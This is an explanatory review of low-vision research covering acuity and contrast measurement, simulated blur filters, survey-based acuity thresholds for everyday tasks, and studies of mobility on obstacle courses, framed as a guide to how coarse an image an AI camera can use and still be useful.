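# How much visual detail everyday tasks need: evidence from low-vision research and its use in designing low-resolution AI perception

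## How visual acuity is measured and what low vision means

Low vision is sight loss that glasses cannot correct and that interferes with everyday activity, but that leaves some useful sight. People with low vision see far less detail than people with normal acuity, yet they walk through towns, find things on a kitchen counter and hold conversations. In the last quarter of the twentieth century, vision scientists began studying how little visual detail a person needs to manage daily life, mostly to help people with impaired sight. Their experiments also offer one way to estimate how coarse an image can get before it stops being useful, which some engineers need to know because they want cameras and AI systems to record as little as possible about the people in front of them.

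### Letter charts and the smallest visible detail

Visual acuity is the finest detail a person can resolve. Clinicians usually measure it with black letters on a white chart, a method Hermann Snellen introduced in the 1860s. The strokes of each letter and the gaps between them are always one fifth as wide as the letter is tall, according to the National Research Council's *Visual Impairments* (2002), a review for the US disability system. The tester finds the smallest letters the person can name and calculates the angle that one stroke makes at the eye. This angle is called the minimum angle of resolution (MAR) and is measured in minutes of arc, or sixtieths of a degree. Standard normal vision has a MAR of 1 minute, though many healthy eyes do better.

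Two other notations express the same measurement. The Snellen fraction is 20/x, where x is 20 times the MAR, so a person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from a letter that a standard eye can read from 200 feet. Metric countries write this as 6/60. LogMAR is the base-10 logarithm of the MAR. Higher values mean poorer acuity, and each increase of 0.3 doubles the size of the smallest visible detail.

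| logMAR | MAR (minutes of arc) | Snellen fraction | Smallest readable letter at 6 m | Smallest detail at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20/20 | 0.9 cm | 0.3 mm |
| 0.3 | 2 | 20/40 | 1.7 cm | 0.6 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20/200 | 8.7 cm | 2.9 mm |
| 1.65 | 45 | 20/890 | 39 cm | 13 mm |
| 2.0 | 100 | 20/2000 | 87 cm | 29 mm |

The value of 1.65 is roughly the acuity that the strongest blurring goggles produce in several of the experiments on steps and ramps. To test people with very poor acuity without printing letters 87 cm tall, the tester moves the chart closer and corrects the score for the distance.

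Older acuity scores call for some caution because many older charts have no row between 20/100 and 20/200. Someone who could have read a 20/125 row is recorded as 20/200, so that score covers people whose finest visible detail differs by a factor of 1.6. The charts that researchers now prefer have five letters in every row, and the letters shrink by 0.1 logMAR from row to row, so each letter is worth 0.02 logMAR.

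### What a task demands

The same angle describes the difficulty of a task. If the detail that matters has size *s* and lies at distance *d*, the angle it makes at the eye, in minutes of arc, is roughly

$$\theta \approx 3438 \times \frac{s}{d}$$

where 3438 is the number of minutes of arc in a radian. A person can in principle make out the detail when this angle is at least as large as their MAR.

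If a door sign has letters 5 cm tall with strokes 1 cm wide, each stroke spans 3.4 minutes of arc from 10 m away, and reading the sign takes an acuity of about 20/69. Halving the distance to 5 m doubles the angle to 6.9 minutes, so 20/138 is enough. A person with 20/20 vision can read this sign from 34 m, a person with 20/200 from 3.4 m, and a person at logMAR 1.65 from about 77 cm.

The hard part of this calculation is choosing *s*, because the critical detail depends on the task. Suppose a lift button is 3 cm across and its numeral has strokes 2 mm wide. Someone standing 1 m away who only has to find the button needs to see a disc that spans 103 minutes of arc, which is about the limit for logMAR 2.0. To choose the right floor by sight, the same person needs to see strokes that span only 6.9 minutes, about one-fifteenth the size.

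### Contrast and field

Letter charts use nearly pure black letters on a nearly pure white background, under good light, and few things outside the clinic have that much contrast. In an example from the National Research Council, the edge of a kerb may differ from the road surface by only a few per cent in lightness. Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see such small differences. The usual test is the Pelli-Robson chart, on which the letters are all the same large size but become fainter. *Visual Function Assessment in Geographic Atrophy*, a review of tests for a retinal disease, describes the chart as having sixteen groups of three letters, each group 0.15 log unit fainter than the one before.

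For dark letters on a lighter background, contrast here is the difference in luminance between background and letter, divided by the luminance of the background. The score is the negative base-10 logarithm of the lowest contrast at which the person can read the letters. A score of 2.0, which is about normal, means that the person can read letters at 1 per cent contrast, while a score of 1.0 means that they need 10 per cent. A person who scores 1.0 will therefore probably miss a kerb edge with 3 per cent contrast, and moving closer helps little because it makes the edge larger but does not increase its contrast.

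The visual field is the angular area a person can see without moving the eyes. With both eyes open, it normally extends 180 to 200 degrees from side to side. Vision is sharpest at the point of fixation and declines steadily away from it, and a letter chart tests only the centre. Some diseases destroy the outer field but spare the middle, so a person can read the bottom row of the chart and still walk into a table. Others destroy the macula, the central part of the retina used for reading, but leave the outer field intact.

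Acuity alone therefore predicts rather little about a particular person. The National Research Council concluded that performance on everyday tasks declines as acuity does, but that people with the same acuity vary widely and there is no acuity at which difficulty suddenly increases. With any cutoff, many people below it will cope better than expected, and many above it will cope worse. Contrast sensitivity tends to fall along with acuity across a population, but an individual's acuity does not give a reliable estimate of their contrast sensitivity. Because performance declines gradually, any figure for the acuity that a task "needs" usually depends on how much failure the researcher was prepared to accept.

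### Who counts as having low vision

The National Eye Institute's *Low Vision* page defines low vision functionally, as a vision problem that makes everyday activities hard and that glasses, contact lenses, medicine or surgery cannot fix. Researchers recruiting participants also want a numerical cutoff, but they do not all use the same one. *Prentice Medal Lecture 2013* (Legge, 2014) gives a common cutoff of acuity below 20/60 or a field narrower than 20 degrees in the better eye. It also offers an everyday test, being unable to read a newspaper at 40 cm with the best available glasses. *How can basic research on spatial cognition enhance the visual accessibility* (Creem-Regehr, Barhorst-Cates and colleagues, 2021) sets the acuity limit at 20/40.

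The US and the World Health Organization (WHO) use different cutoffs for blindness. Under US law, as described in the Social Security Administration's *Statutory Blindness* (2014), a person is blind if the better eye has an acuity of 20/200 or less with a correcting lens, or a field no wider than 20 degrees. Americans call this "legally blind". The WHO sets its cutoff at half that acuity. *Trends in the Burden of Vision Impairment in Saudi Arabia, 1990–2023* applies a version of the WHO definition in which acuity below 3/60 (20/400) counts as blindness, and acuity from there up to 6/60 (20/200) counts as severe impairment. The WHO figures are also based on how well people see with the glasses they actually wear, so they include some people who only need a better pair.

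A legally blind person may therefore see quite a lot. With acuity of exactly 20/200, they could read the door sign described above from across a small room. Creem-Regehr and colleagues cite an estimate of 441.5 million people with impaired vision worldwide, of whom about 8 per cent are blind. Most of the others use their remaining sight to get around and recognise things.

### Real and simulated low vision

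Experiments on how much detail a task needs draw on two groups, the obvious one being people with low vision. They have often had years to learn how to use what they see, and researchers want to measure much of that skill. But their conditions vary, many of them are old, and eye disease seldom reduces only acuity.

The alternative is to blur the vision of sighted volunteers, who are often students. The experimenter can then choose the acuity and compare the same person with and without blur. But the volunteers lack practice at seeing with blurred vision. Creem-Regehr and colleagues acknowledge that simulated low vision reproduces neither people's adaptation to sight loss nor the variety of real conditions. In the one task they compare directly, recognising steps and ramps, people with real low vision did better than blurred volunteers. Lanca and Volcic (2025) also point out in *How to simulate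 visual impairment for research in visual perception?* that there is no standard way to simulate low vision.

Most physical methods of reducing acuity use a translucent sheet that scatters light, which removes fine detail but leaves large shapes visible. Bangerter filters, which stick onto spectacle lenses, are one common type, but their labels are only a rough guide. In *The Effect of Bangerter Filters on Visual Acuity and Contrast Sensitivity*, a filter labeled 0.2, equivalent to 20/100, reduced wearers' acuity to an average of logMAR 0.53, or about 20/68. A single filter cannot worsen acuity beyond about logMAR 1.0. *Biological Action Identification Does Not Require Early Visual Input for Development* needed logMAR 1.3, so it stacked filters until each volunteer's measured acuity reached that level.

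Scattering also reduces contrast, probably by more than a typical eye disease does. In *The effects of simulated monocular and binocular vision impairment*, an experiment on football penalty kicks, goggles with five layers of theatrical lighting filter gave an acuity of logMAR 0.72 and a contrast sensitivity of only 0.65. Two groups of patients in a reading study described below had average acuities on either side of that, 0.64 and 0.82, but higher average contrast sensitivities of 1.16 and 0.96. The comparison is rough because the studies used different contrast charts, but it suggests that the goggled volunteers needed two or three times as much contrast as the patients did to see letters. When someone wearing goggles misses a step, lost contrast may be as much the cause as lost detail, and the experiment will then overstate the acuity the task needs.

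### Digital filters

Software can set the two losses separately. It treats an image as a sum of striped patterns, from broad to fine. A pattern's fineness is its spatial frequency, measured in cycles per degree, where one cycle is a dark stripe plus a light one. A person's contrast sensitivity function is a curve showing the faintest pattern they can see at each spatial frequency. On logarithmic axes, it looks like a lopsided hump. Its height corresponds to the Pelli-Robson score, and its right end, beyond which the person can't see even full-contrast patterns, corresponds to acuity. Earlier measurements had shown that the curves of people with low vision have about the same shape as the normal curve, but are shifted left (less acuity), down (less contrast sensitivity) or both.

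*Simulating visibility under reduced acuity and contrast sensitivity* (Thompson, Legge and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter whose settings are two standard clinical scores, one for acuity and one for contrast sensitivity. The filter splits an image into bands of spatial frequency and removes only the detail whose contrast is too low for the simulated eye to see. Six sighted people then read filtered letters, and the smallest size at which they got seven out of ten right was very close to the acuity the filter was set to simulate. Some of this agreement came from tuning one parameter to produce it, but a single value of that parameter worked across the range of acuities tested.

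This value puts the limit of normal vision at 14 cycles per degree, whereas the usual figure is 30 or more. At 14 cycles per degree, a 20/20 letter is about 1.2 cycles wide, but its five alternating strokes and gaps make 2.5 cycles. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people may be able to name letters without resolving the individual strokes. If so, the MAR is good for comparing eyes and tasks but overstates the detail that recognition requires.

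Xiong, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision*, put a simpler filter to a harder test. Erasing faint content leaves ripples around letters, so their filter only dims each spatial frequency *f*, by the ratio of low-vision to normal sensitivity:

$$F(f)=\frac{S_{LV}(f)}{S_{NV}(f)}, \qquad S_{LV}(f)=\min\left(b\,S_{NV}(f/a),\; S_{NV}(f)\right)$$

Here *a* shifts the normal curve to the left, *b* lowers it, and the minimum keeps the simulated eye from seeing better than a normal one. For example, with *a* at 0.063 and *b* at 1, the filter should reduce a young adult's acuity to logMAR 0.97, which matches the measured average.

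Thirty-six sighted young adults tested 40 such settings between them, reading an acuity chart, a Pelli-Robson chart and a chart of sentences in shrinking print. In 38 of the 40 settings, the measured acuity was within 0.2 logMAR of the target or not reliably different from it. The two exceptions had the lowest simulated contrast sensitivities. Measured contrast sensitivity missed its target in seven settings, all with simulated acuities near or beyond logMAR 1.5. The chart may explain these errors, because Pelli-Robson letters viewed from 1 m are about as small as a person with an acuity of logMAR 1.5 can read at any contrast. Xiong and colleagues reported that measured values matched their targets for acuities better than logMAR 1.5 (about 20/630) and contrast sensitivities above 0.15.

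They then used the sighted readers' results to predict how 58 people with low vision would read, given only each person's acuity and contrast sensitivity. Thirty of the 58 had macular disease. For the smallest readable print, the predictions agreed with the measurements in the macular group and were 0.16 logMAR too large in the others. Predictions of the smallest print that people could read at full speed were also accurate up to logMAR 2.0, the limit of what the test could reliably measure. But the filter overestimated top reading speed by 32 per cent in people with macular disease and by 17 per cent in the rest, though the second gap could be due to chance. Age does not seem to explain the errors, at least for print size. In 15 sighted people with an average age of 68, acuity and contrast sensitivity accounted for the smallest readable print without any adjustment for age. The more likely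 causes are holes in the visual field and unsteady eye movements, which no blur filter includes.

This pattern is fairly encouraging for estimating how much detail a task needs. Blur approximates the threshold for seeing the information at all, but is less accurate for how fluently a person can use it. However, the test covered only letters and sentences. The goggles in the best-known experiments on steps also blur vision to about logMAR 1.65, which is beyond the range in which even the digital filter had a confirmed match.

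## Acuity thresholds for a hundred everyday tasks

A letter-chart score does not directly show whether someone can tell a fork from a spoon or recognise a neighbour across the road, but one way to find out is to ask people with known acuities what they can see. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota, *Beyond eye charts, the daily challenges for people with impaired vision*, Wu (2023) asked 385 adults 100 yes/no questions about familiar objects. Earlier questionnaires had asked about tasks such as recognising faces without specifying the distance, which, together with size, determines the angle at the eye. Most of Wu's questions fix the distance, for example by placing the object at arm's length or on the table in front of the person.

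The participants came from four American universities: 151 from Ohio State, 130 from Johns Hopkins, 65 from Minnesota and 39 from Alabama at Birmingham. They were 18 to 93 years old and averaged about 56. Their acuities ranged from logMAR -0.3 (20/10) to 2.0 (20/2000) and averaged 0.58 (20/76), and 68 per cent of participants had acuities in the low-vision range. Interviewers asked the questions by phone or in a clinic, which took 30 minutes to an hour, and asked participants to assume good lighting.

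### From answers to thresholds

Wu analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for scoring tests. It places people and questions on the same scale, so that a person's ability and a question's difficulty come out in the same units, called logits. The chance that a person says yes to a question is

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{e^{a(\theta-b)}}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

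where θ is the person's ability to see everyday details, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is its discriminability, or how sharply it separates people who can see the thing from people who can't. When θ equals *b*, the chance is exactly one half.

The question with the highest discriminability was whether a person can see which end of a toothbrush on the counter has the bristles (*a* = 5.45). Someone whose ability is half a logit above the question's difficulty has a 94 per cent chance of saying yes, and someone half a logit below has a 6 per cent chance. The question with the lowest was about seeing the black patches on a football held at arm's length (*a* = 1.43), and the equivalent chances are 67 and 33 per cent. Answers about the football therefore depend on much besides the ability that the other questions measure.

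The model uses no eye-chart scores at all. To bring acuity in, Wu fitted a straight line to the participants' ability scores and their measured acuities:

$$\text{estimated logMAR}=0.59-0.33\,\theta$$

Substituting a question's difficulty *b* for θ in this equation gives the question's acuity threshold. Wu interprets this as the acuity at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. For the question about the needle's eye, *b* is 1.29 and the threshold is about 0.15.

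The correlation between estimated and measured acuity was 0.73, and the average error was 0.23 logMAR, or about two lines of a modern chart. Guessing the group average for everyone would have given an average error of about 0.35, if acuities were roughly normally distributed. The answers therefore help estimate acuity, but they are far too imprecise to replace a chart. Errors were larger for people with poorer acuity.

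This selection from Wu's list runs from the least demanding question to the most demanding:

| What the person can see | Threshold (logMAR) | Snellen fraction |
|---|---|---|
| White lines of the parking space they are standing in | 1.47 | 20/590 |
| Outline of a pavement bordered by grass | 1.40 | 20/500 |
| White stripes of a pedestrian crossing, from the kerb | 1.29 | 20/390 |
| Which is the knife, fork and spoon at their place | 1.17 | 20/300 |
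| Whether the moon is half or full | 0.99 | 20/200 |
| Where a dropped credit card lies on the floor | 0.99 | 20/200 |
| Colour of a traffic light, waiting to cross in daylight | 0.93 | 20/170 |
| A friend's face across a dinner table | 0.89 | 20/160 |
| Smile or frown across a table | 0.85 | 20/140 |
| Numbers on lift buttons | 0.79 | 20/120 |
| Letters on a computer keyboard | 0.71 | 20/100 |
| Street sign at a residential crossing | 0.51 | 20/65 |
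| A friend's face across a residential street | 0.40 | 20/50 |
| Posted menu in a fast-food restaurant | 0.36 | 20/46 |
| Neighbour's smile or frown across a residential street | 0.33 | 20/43 |
| Newspaper articles at 40 cm | 0.32 | 20/42 |
| Eye of a needle at arm's length | 0.15 | 20/28 |

Fifty-nine of the 100 thresholds lie in the middle of this range, between 0.70 and 1.10, and only three are finer than 0.30.

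A threshold is also the midpoint of a wide spread. *Screening Questions to Identify Low Vision and Acuity-Defined Legal Blindness* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study of the same 385 people, which looked for single questions that could stand in for an eye test. The best question for legal blindness was about keyboard letters. Of the people with acuities of 20/200 or worse, 89 per cent said they could not read them, but so did 29 per cent of the people with better acuities. The 11 per cent of the legally blind group who said they could read them may lean closer, since the question does not say how far away the keyboard is. The best question for low vision was about the fast-food menu, which 89 per cent of people with 20/40 or worse said they could not read, against 19 per cent of the rest.

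### The friend across the street

We can check the thresholds by comparing the two questions about a friend's face. Someone across a dinner table is about 1 m away, and someone across a residential street is perhaps 10 m away. At ten times the distance, a face makes an angle one-tenth as large, so recognising it should take acuity 1.0 logMAR better. The thresholds, 0.89 and 0.40, differ by only 0.49. The thresholds for the two questions about smiles, 0.85 and 0.33, also differ by only 0.52.

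Extra cues could explain some of this. People recognise friends across a street by their build, walk and clothes, even if the question specifies the face, and these cues would make the distant task easier than the angle suggests. But people cannot tell from clothes whether a neighbour is smiling, and the gap for smiles is hardly any wider. Self-report might also matter, because few people have ever tried to recognise a friend across a table by sight alone. They usually already know who is sitting there. But a general tendency to overrate or underrate one's own sight would shift both answers in the same direction and barely change the gap.

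The shortage of participants with very poor acuity doesn't explain this either, though it does make the coarsest thresholds unreliable. The standard error is 0.54 logits for the parking lines, or 0.18 logMAR on Wu's conversion, but only 0.05 logits for the face across the table.

The most important cause is probably the line that converts ability into acuity. Wu's line gives the average acuity of people with a given ability score, which is the right way to estimate someone's acuity from their answers. But when two measures are imperfectly correlated, such predictions are always less spread out around the average than the real values. The survey's estimated acuities run only from about -0.1 to 1.5, while the measured ones ran from -0.3 to 2.0. The thresholds come from the same equation, so they are compressed in the same way.

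A threshold requires the opposite prediction. To find the acuity at which half of people say yes, one has to take people with a particular acuity and ask whether their average ability matches the question's difficulty. The line for this prediction is steeper than Wu's by a factor of one over the square of the correlation:

$$\text{threshold}\approx 0.59-\frac{0.33}{0.73^2}\,b\approx 0.59-0.62\,b$$

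With this line, the thresholds for a friend's face become about 1.15 across a table and 0.26 across a street, a gap of 0.9. For smiles the gap is 0.97. Both gaps are close to the 1.0 expected from the angles, so there is little left for the other explanations to account for.

This rough correction is based on the summary figures in the thesis. A proper one would fit each question directly against measured acuity, which requires the original answers. The rough correction assumes that ability falls steadily as acuity worsens across the whole range. For the parking lines it gives 2.2, a poorer acuity than any participant had.

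### Checking other items against their size

The sizes of several other objects in the survey are easy to estimate. The moon is especially useful because it is about 31 minutes of arc across for every observer. A half moon lacks a piece about 15 minutes wide, so telling it from a full moon should be possible up to about logMAR 1.2. The next table compares this and six other estimates with Wu's thresholds and the corrected ones. Wu did not measure any objects, so the dimensions are plausible values, and the newsprint figure comes from a published estimate.

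| Item | Critical detail | logMAR from its angle | Wu's threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lines | 10 cm line, seen at a slant from 2 m | 2.1 | 1.47 | 2.2 |
| Black piano keys | 1 cm wide, at 60 cm | 1.8 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| Half or full moon | 15 minutes of arc | 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| Lift numbers | 2 mm strokes, at 60 cm | 1.1 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Traffic light | 30 cm lamp, at 20 m | 1.7 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
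| Dropped credit card | 5.4 cm side, at 1.6 m | 2.1 | 0.99 | 1.3 |
| Newsprint | Smallest readable print, at 40 cm | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The correction works well for the parking lines, the piano keys and the lift numbers. For the moon, it overshoots by about as much as Wu's figure undershoots. The credit card and the traffic light remain much harder to see than their size suggests, probably for reasons other than acuity. Some participants asked the interviewers whether to consider the colours of the card and the floor. A grey card on a grey floor is hard to find at any acuity, and people with holes in their visual field may have to search for a card even when the contrast is good. A traffic light in daylight may be pale against a bright sky, and some eye diseases impair colour vision.

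Another pair of questions doesn't require guessing distances, because both concern a CD on a table. A CD is eight times as wide as its central hole, so seeing its outline should be possible at an acuity 0.9 logMAR poorer than seeing the hole. Wu's thresholds are 1.26 for the outline and 1.11 for the hole, and correcting them only widens the gap from 0.15 to about 0.3. The estimate for the outline is imprecise, but the result is consistent with the one for the credit card. Once an object is large, making it even larger does not help much, and contrast and visual field matter more.

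The newsprint estimate comes from *Visual Task Performance*, the chapter on everyday tasks in the National Research Council's 2002 review. It reports that a person with a reading acuity of 20/50 (logMAR 0.4) can just make out newsprint at 40 cm, and that fluent reading requires print at least twice as large as the smallest a person can read. Reading newsprint comfortably at that distance therefore requires an acuity of about 20/25 (logMAR 0.1). Wu's threshold of 0.32 is near the limit for making out the words, and the corrected threshold matches the limit for comfortable reading. Participants could have understood "able to read" in either sense.

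Reading glasses add to the uncertainty. Most people over 50 need them to focus at arm's length, and some participants may have pictured themselves without them, which would make fine close-up tasks seem harder than distance acuity alone would suggest. For these tasks the correction probably goes too far. It moves the threshold for seeing a needle's eye to -0.2, well beyond 20/20, even though a slot half a millimetre wide at arm's length spans almost 3 minutes of arc.

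Wu's thresholds are therefore probably too strict for coarse tasks. If the contrast is good, people can likely make out pavements, crossing stripes, cutlery and a face across a table at acuities 0.2 to 0.7 logMAR poorer than those listed. The thresholds for faces and smiles across a street are probably too lenient by 0.1 to 0.2 logMAR. Thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.75 logMAR are the safest to use as listed, because the two lines cross near the average participant and give nearly the same values in that range.

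The choice makes a large difference for people with poor sight. A person with an acuity of logMAR 1.2 would be more likely than not to say yes to only about ten of the 100 questions according to Wu's thresholds, but to about forty according to the corrected ones.

### Timing people instead of asking them

Self-reports mix what people can do with what they expect of themselves and how hard they find the tasks. West, Rubin and colleagues (2002) avoided this problem in *How Does Visual Impairment Affect Performance on Tasks of Everyday Life?* by measuring how well people performed the tasks. Their data came from the Salisbury Eye Evaluation, a study of 2,520 people aged 65 to 84 in a Maryland town. The researchers drew a random sample from the records of Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, and 65 per cent of those they approached completed both the interview and the clinic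 visit. Most participants had fairly good sight, unlike Wu's.

Four tasks involved moving about: walking 4 m, climbing stairs, going down stairs, and getting up from a chair and stepping away. Three involved using the hands: putting a key in a lock, pushing a plug into a socket, and dialing a rotary telephone. The two most visually demanding tasks were reading newsprint-sized text aloud from a screen and telling faces apart. In the face test, people saw four photographs, three showing the same person in different poses, and had to pick the photograph of someone else. West and colleagues used each person's better eye, with any glasses they normally wore.

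Speeds and scores fell steadily as acuity worsened, starting from 20/20 or better, without the sudden drop the researchers had hoped to find. For some tasks, the slope changed. Reading speed fell most steeply until acuity worsened to about logMAR 0.5, then levelled off. For the three hand tasks, the decline continued to about logMAR 0.7.

To get cutoffs anyway, West and colleagues counted people as disabled on a task if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. That meant reading fewer than 90 words a minute, identifying no more than about half the faces, or taking about 19 seconds or longer to get the key into the lock. They then looked for the acuity beyond which more than half of people were disabled. For reading it was 0.2 (20/30), and beyond 0.3 (20/40) 90 per cent were disabled. For faces it was about 0.3. For moving about, fewer than half were disabled even at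 1.0 (20/200), and too few participants had poorer acuity to show where the cutoff was.

These figures put the tasks in the same order as Wu's, and the reading cutoff of 0.2 lies between Wu's newsprint threshold and the corrected one. The faces on the screen were 3.2 degrees tall, about the size of a real face seen from 3.6 m away. If only the angle matters, a cutoff of 0.3 at that distance corresponds to about 0.85 across a table. This is close to Wu's threshold of 0.89, but the task was to match photographs of a stranger in different poses, which is harder than recognising a friend. The threshold for a friend should therefore be more lenient than 0.85, as the corrected figure of 1.15 is.

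Setting the bar at two standard deviations below average would have made all these cutoffs much more lenient. Some people who read fewer than 90 words a minute reported no significant problem, while others reported extreme difficulty. The National Academies chapter cites a clinical estimate that 44 words a minute is enough for reading mail, recipes and labels. West and colleagues concluded that any single acuity or contrast sensitivity cutoff for disability is arbitrary, because the level at which most people have trouble depends on the task.

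### What acuity leaves out

The Salisbury study also measured contrast sensitivity, which made it possible to separate the effects of two losses that usually occur together. Acuity and contrast sensitivity had a correlation of 0.81, but people with reduced contrast sensitivity still varied a good deal in acuity. When West and colleagues included both measures in a statistical model, along with age, sex, race, education, cognition and other illnesses, each independently helped predict performance on almost every task. The exception was stairs, where acuity did not help predict how fast people went up or down once the model included contrast sensitivity.

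More than half of people were disabled in reading at a contrast sensitivity of 1.4 or below, where a reader needs letters with at least 4 per cent contrast. The threshold for moving about was 0.9, or about 13 per cent contrast. People seem to notice a loss before they reach either threshold. AJMC (2026), a US health-care journal, reported on a study by Xu and colleagues in which older Americans began to perceive visual disability at a contrast sensitivity of 1.60, or 2.5 per cent contrast.

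Wu collected contrast scores for 289 of the 385 participants but set each question's threshold by acuity alone. The threshold of 1.40 for the outline of a pavement therefore comes from people who had typically lost contrast sensitivity as well as acuity. A person or camera with the same acuity but normal contrast sensitivity would probably do better, particularly with large, faint things like pavements and steps. This is another reason to think the coarse thresholds overstate how much detail a task needs.

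Even with all the other factors included, the Salisbury models explained only 21 to 57 per cent of the variation in performance, depending on the task.

### Which tasks people want help with

Wu chose tasks in advance, as did West and colleagues, and neither list reflects how often a task comes up or how much people care about it. In *Everyday visual demands of people with low vision*, Starke, Golubova and colleagues (2020) let people with low vision choose the tasks. They gave 32 people in Britain spectacles with a built-in video camera for about a week and asked them to record every situation in which they would use "a perfect sight aid". The participants were aged 18 to 87, with an average acuity of logMAR 1.2 (about 20/320) and an average contrast sensitivity of 0.8.

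The recordings contained 612 separate tasks, and reading made up 49 per cent of them. Three tasks each came up for 59 per cent of participants: finding something on a crowded shelf, reading package labels, and using the dials, buttons and remote controls of appliances. Signs came up for 53 per cent and watching television for 44 per cent. Problems with moving about were less common. A quarter of participants recorded crossing a street, 19 per cent avoiding obstacles and 13 per cent going up or down steps. The thing they wanted to see was within reach in 68 per cent of the scenes, and 58 per cent of the scenes were at home.

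This fits the thresholds fairly well. The participants' acuity was typically good enough to follow a pavement but far too poor to read small print. Wu's threshold is 0.57 for the numbers on a microwave keypad at arm's length and 0.42 for the raised numbers on a credit card, so someone with an acuity of 1.2 would need to magnify the keypad about four times and the card about six times. Starke and colleagues judged that participants could not complete 29 per cent of the recorded tasks without help, including choosing the right bus and getting money from a cash machine.

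Starke and colleagues also estimated the size of what the person was trying to see, which was less than 2 degrees across in about half of cases. They convert 2 degrees to logMAR 2.08, but this is not the acuity the task needs, because they measured whole objects and, for text, single letters. A jar's size is its width, even if the person wants to know what is in it. A letter 2 degrees tall has strokes 24 minutes of arc wide, so reading it takes an acuity of about logMAR 1.4.

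Surprisingly few participants recorded wanting to recognise someone, only 9 per cent across a room and 3 per cent up close. The study's method may have kept these figures low, so they are weak evidence of how much faces matter to participants. Participants had to get verbal consent from anyone they filmed in a private place, and Starke and colleagues acknowledge that some may have felt uncomfortable recording in public. It's also hard to stop and describe failing to recognise an acquaintance while that person is standing there. One of the earlier studies they compare their results with did list face recognition among people's difficulties.

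A more serious gap is the lack of a threshold for finding an object on a crowded shelf. Nearly all of Wu's questions concern a single object in a known position, such as an apple on the table or a switch on the wall. To find one jar among thirty similar ones, a person has to search, and may have to tell the jars apart by a label, a colour or a slight difference in shape. Wu's closest question is about telling the keys on a ring apart at arm's length, which has a threshold of 0.76, but in that task the person is already looking at the keys.

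## Walking and avoiding obstacles

The Salisbury study had too few participants with very poor acuity to show how poor acuity must be before most people have trouble moving about. Other researchers have looked for that limit on obstacle courses, testing either people with much poorer sight or sighted volunteers with degraded vision.

### Obstacle courses

In a typical experiment, a person walks through a maze or a cluttered corridor while an experimenter follows with a stopwatch and counts mistakes. Kumaran, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Vision-Guided Mobility Assessment for RPE65-Associated Retinal Dystrophy*, tested people with a rare inherited eye disease that mainly affects vision in dim light. They recorded an error whenever someone touched a barrier, stumbled or got lost. They also timed everyone on a clear, straight path, because some people walk slowly for reasons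 unrelated to sight. Comparing the two speeds gives the percentage of preferred walking speed (PPWS):

$$\text{PPWS}=100\times\frac{\text{speed through the obstacles}}{\text{speed on a clear path}}$$

Someone who walks at 1.2 m/s on the clear path and 0.6 m/s among the obstacles scores 50 per cent of their preferred speed. Researchers usually need to count errors as well, since a person can avoid most obstacles by walking very slowly. Lovie-Kitchin, Soong and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Field Size Criteria for Mobility Rehabilitation Referral*, classed people's mobility as inadequate only if they both walked at less than 38 per cent of their preferred speed and hit obstacles more than six times.

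These measurements are noisy. When the patients in the RPE65 study walked the maze a second time, in the opposite direction, their speed typically changed by between -0.43 and 0.25 m/s. Their average speeds ranged from only 0.14 to 1.6 m/s, so a small study could easily miss a modest effect of acuity.

### How much vision a maze takes

In a 1987 chapter, *The visual requirements of mobility*, the vision scientist Denis Pelli tested how far vision could be degraded before sighted people had trouble walking through a maze. According to the summary in *Motion parallax* (Jobling, Mansfield and colleagues, 1997), their accuracy and walking time suffered only when acuity was poorer than logMAR 2.0 (20/2000), contrast was reduced by 96 per cent, or the visual field was close to 10 degrees.

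All three are severe losses. At logMAR 2.0, the smallest visible detail is ten times as large as at the US limit for legal blindness. Cutting contrast by 96 per cent would lower a normal Pelli-Robson score from 2.0 to about 0.6. A 10-degree field covers a circle only 35 cm across at a distance of 2 m.

In a paper on walking in dim light published by the National Academies, the optometrist Ian Bailey describes an earlier report by Pelli and a colleague that put the limit for the visual field even lower, at 7 degrees. The two researchers narrowed the view with tapering cones mounted on spectacles. Bailey considers this a somewhat poor imitation of real field loss because the opening moved with the head and not with the eyes.

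### Acuity, contrast and field in people with low vision

In 1982, Bailey and James Marron tested 19 legally blind people at a residential rehabilitation centre in California, on an outdoor course that included a city block and in a 12 m corridor with obstacles. Acuity predicted very little of how well they did. Visual field size and contrast sensitivity were each moderately good predictors, and the two together were substantially better. People with fields of 20 degrees or less consistently had trouble. Problems also became likely when peak log contrast sensitivity fell to about 1.2, meaning that the faintest pattern a person could see had about 6 per cent contrast.

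Later studies mostly agree, though they differ on whether contrast sensitivity or the extent of the visual field matters more. *Visual correlates of obstacle avoidance in adults with low vision* (1998) found that the best predictors were field extent and the ability to scan a scene, even among participants whose main loss was in acuity. In *Visual factors and mobility in persons with age-related macular degeneration*, Kuyk and Elliott (1999) tested 41 people on an obstacle course, in a hallway and on a residential street. Contrast sensitivity and field extent mattered most, and combinations of visual measures explained 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in performance. In *Mobility of people with retinitis pigmentosa as a function of vision*, Haymes, Guest and colleagues (1996) studied people with a disease that usually destroys the outer field first. Contrast sensitivity and field explained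 64 per cent of the variation in their performance in a shopping mall.

In the RPE65 study, two measures of the visual field predicted speed through the maze, but acuity and contrast sensitivity did not. The field measures predicted speed specifically at 16 lux, about the light of dusk, and 4 lux, about the light of a residential street at night, so the study is weaker evidence about walking in daylight.

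Some of these studies were also unlikely to detect an effect of acuity. Marron and Bailey included nobody with good overall vision. The RPE65 study had only 19 patients, and half of the children had acuities between logMAR 0.7 and 0.9. In the much larger Salisbury sample, acuity helped predict walking speed even after West and colleagues adjusted for contrast sensitivity.

Acuity may also affect how much people move around in daily life. In *Evaluation of real-world mobility in age-related macular degeneration*, each 0.1 logMAR of lost acuity was associated with about 11 per cent less physical activity, after adjustment for other factors. Each 0.1 log unit of lost contrast sensitivity was associated with 13 per cent less. But how active people are depends on their confidence and habits as well as on whether they can see obstacles.

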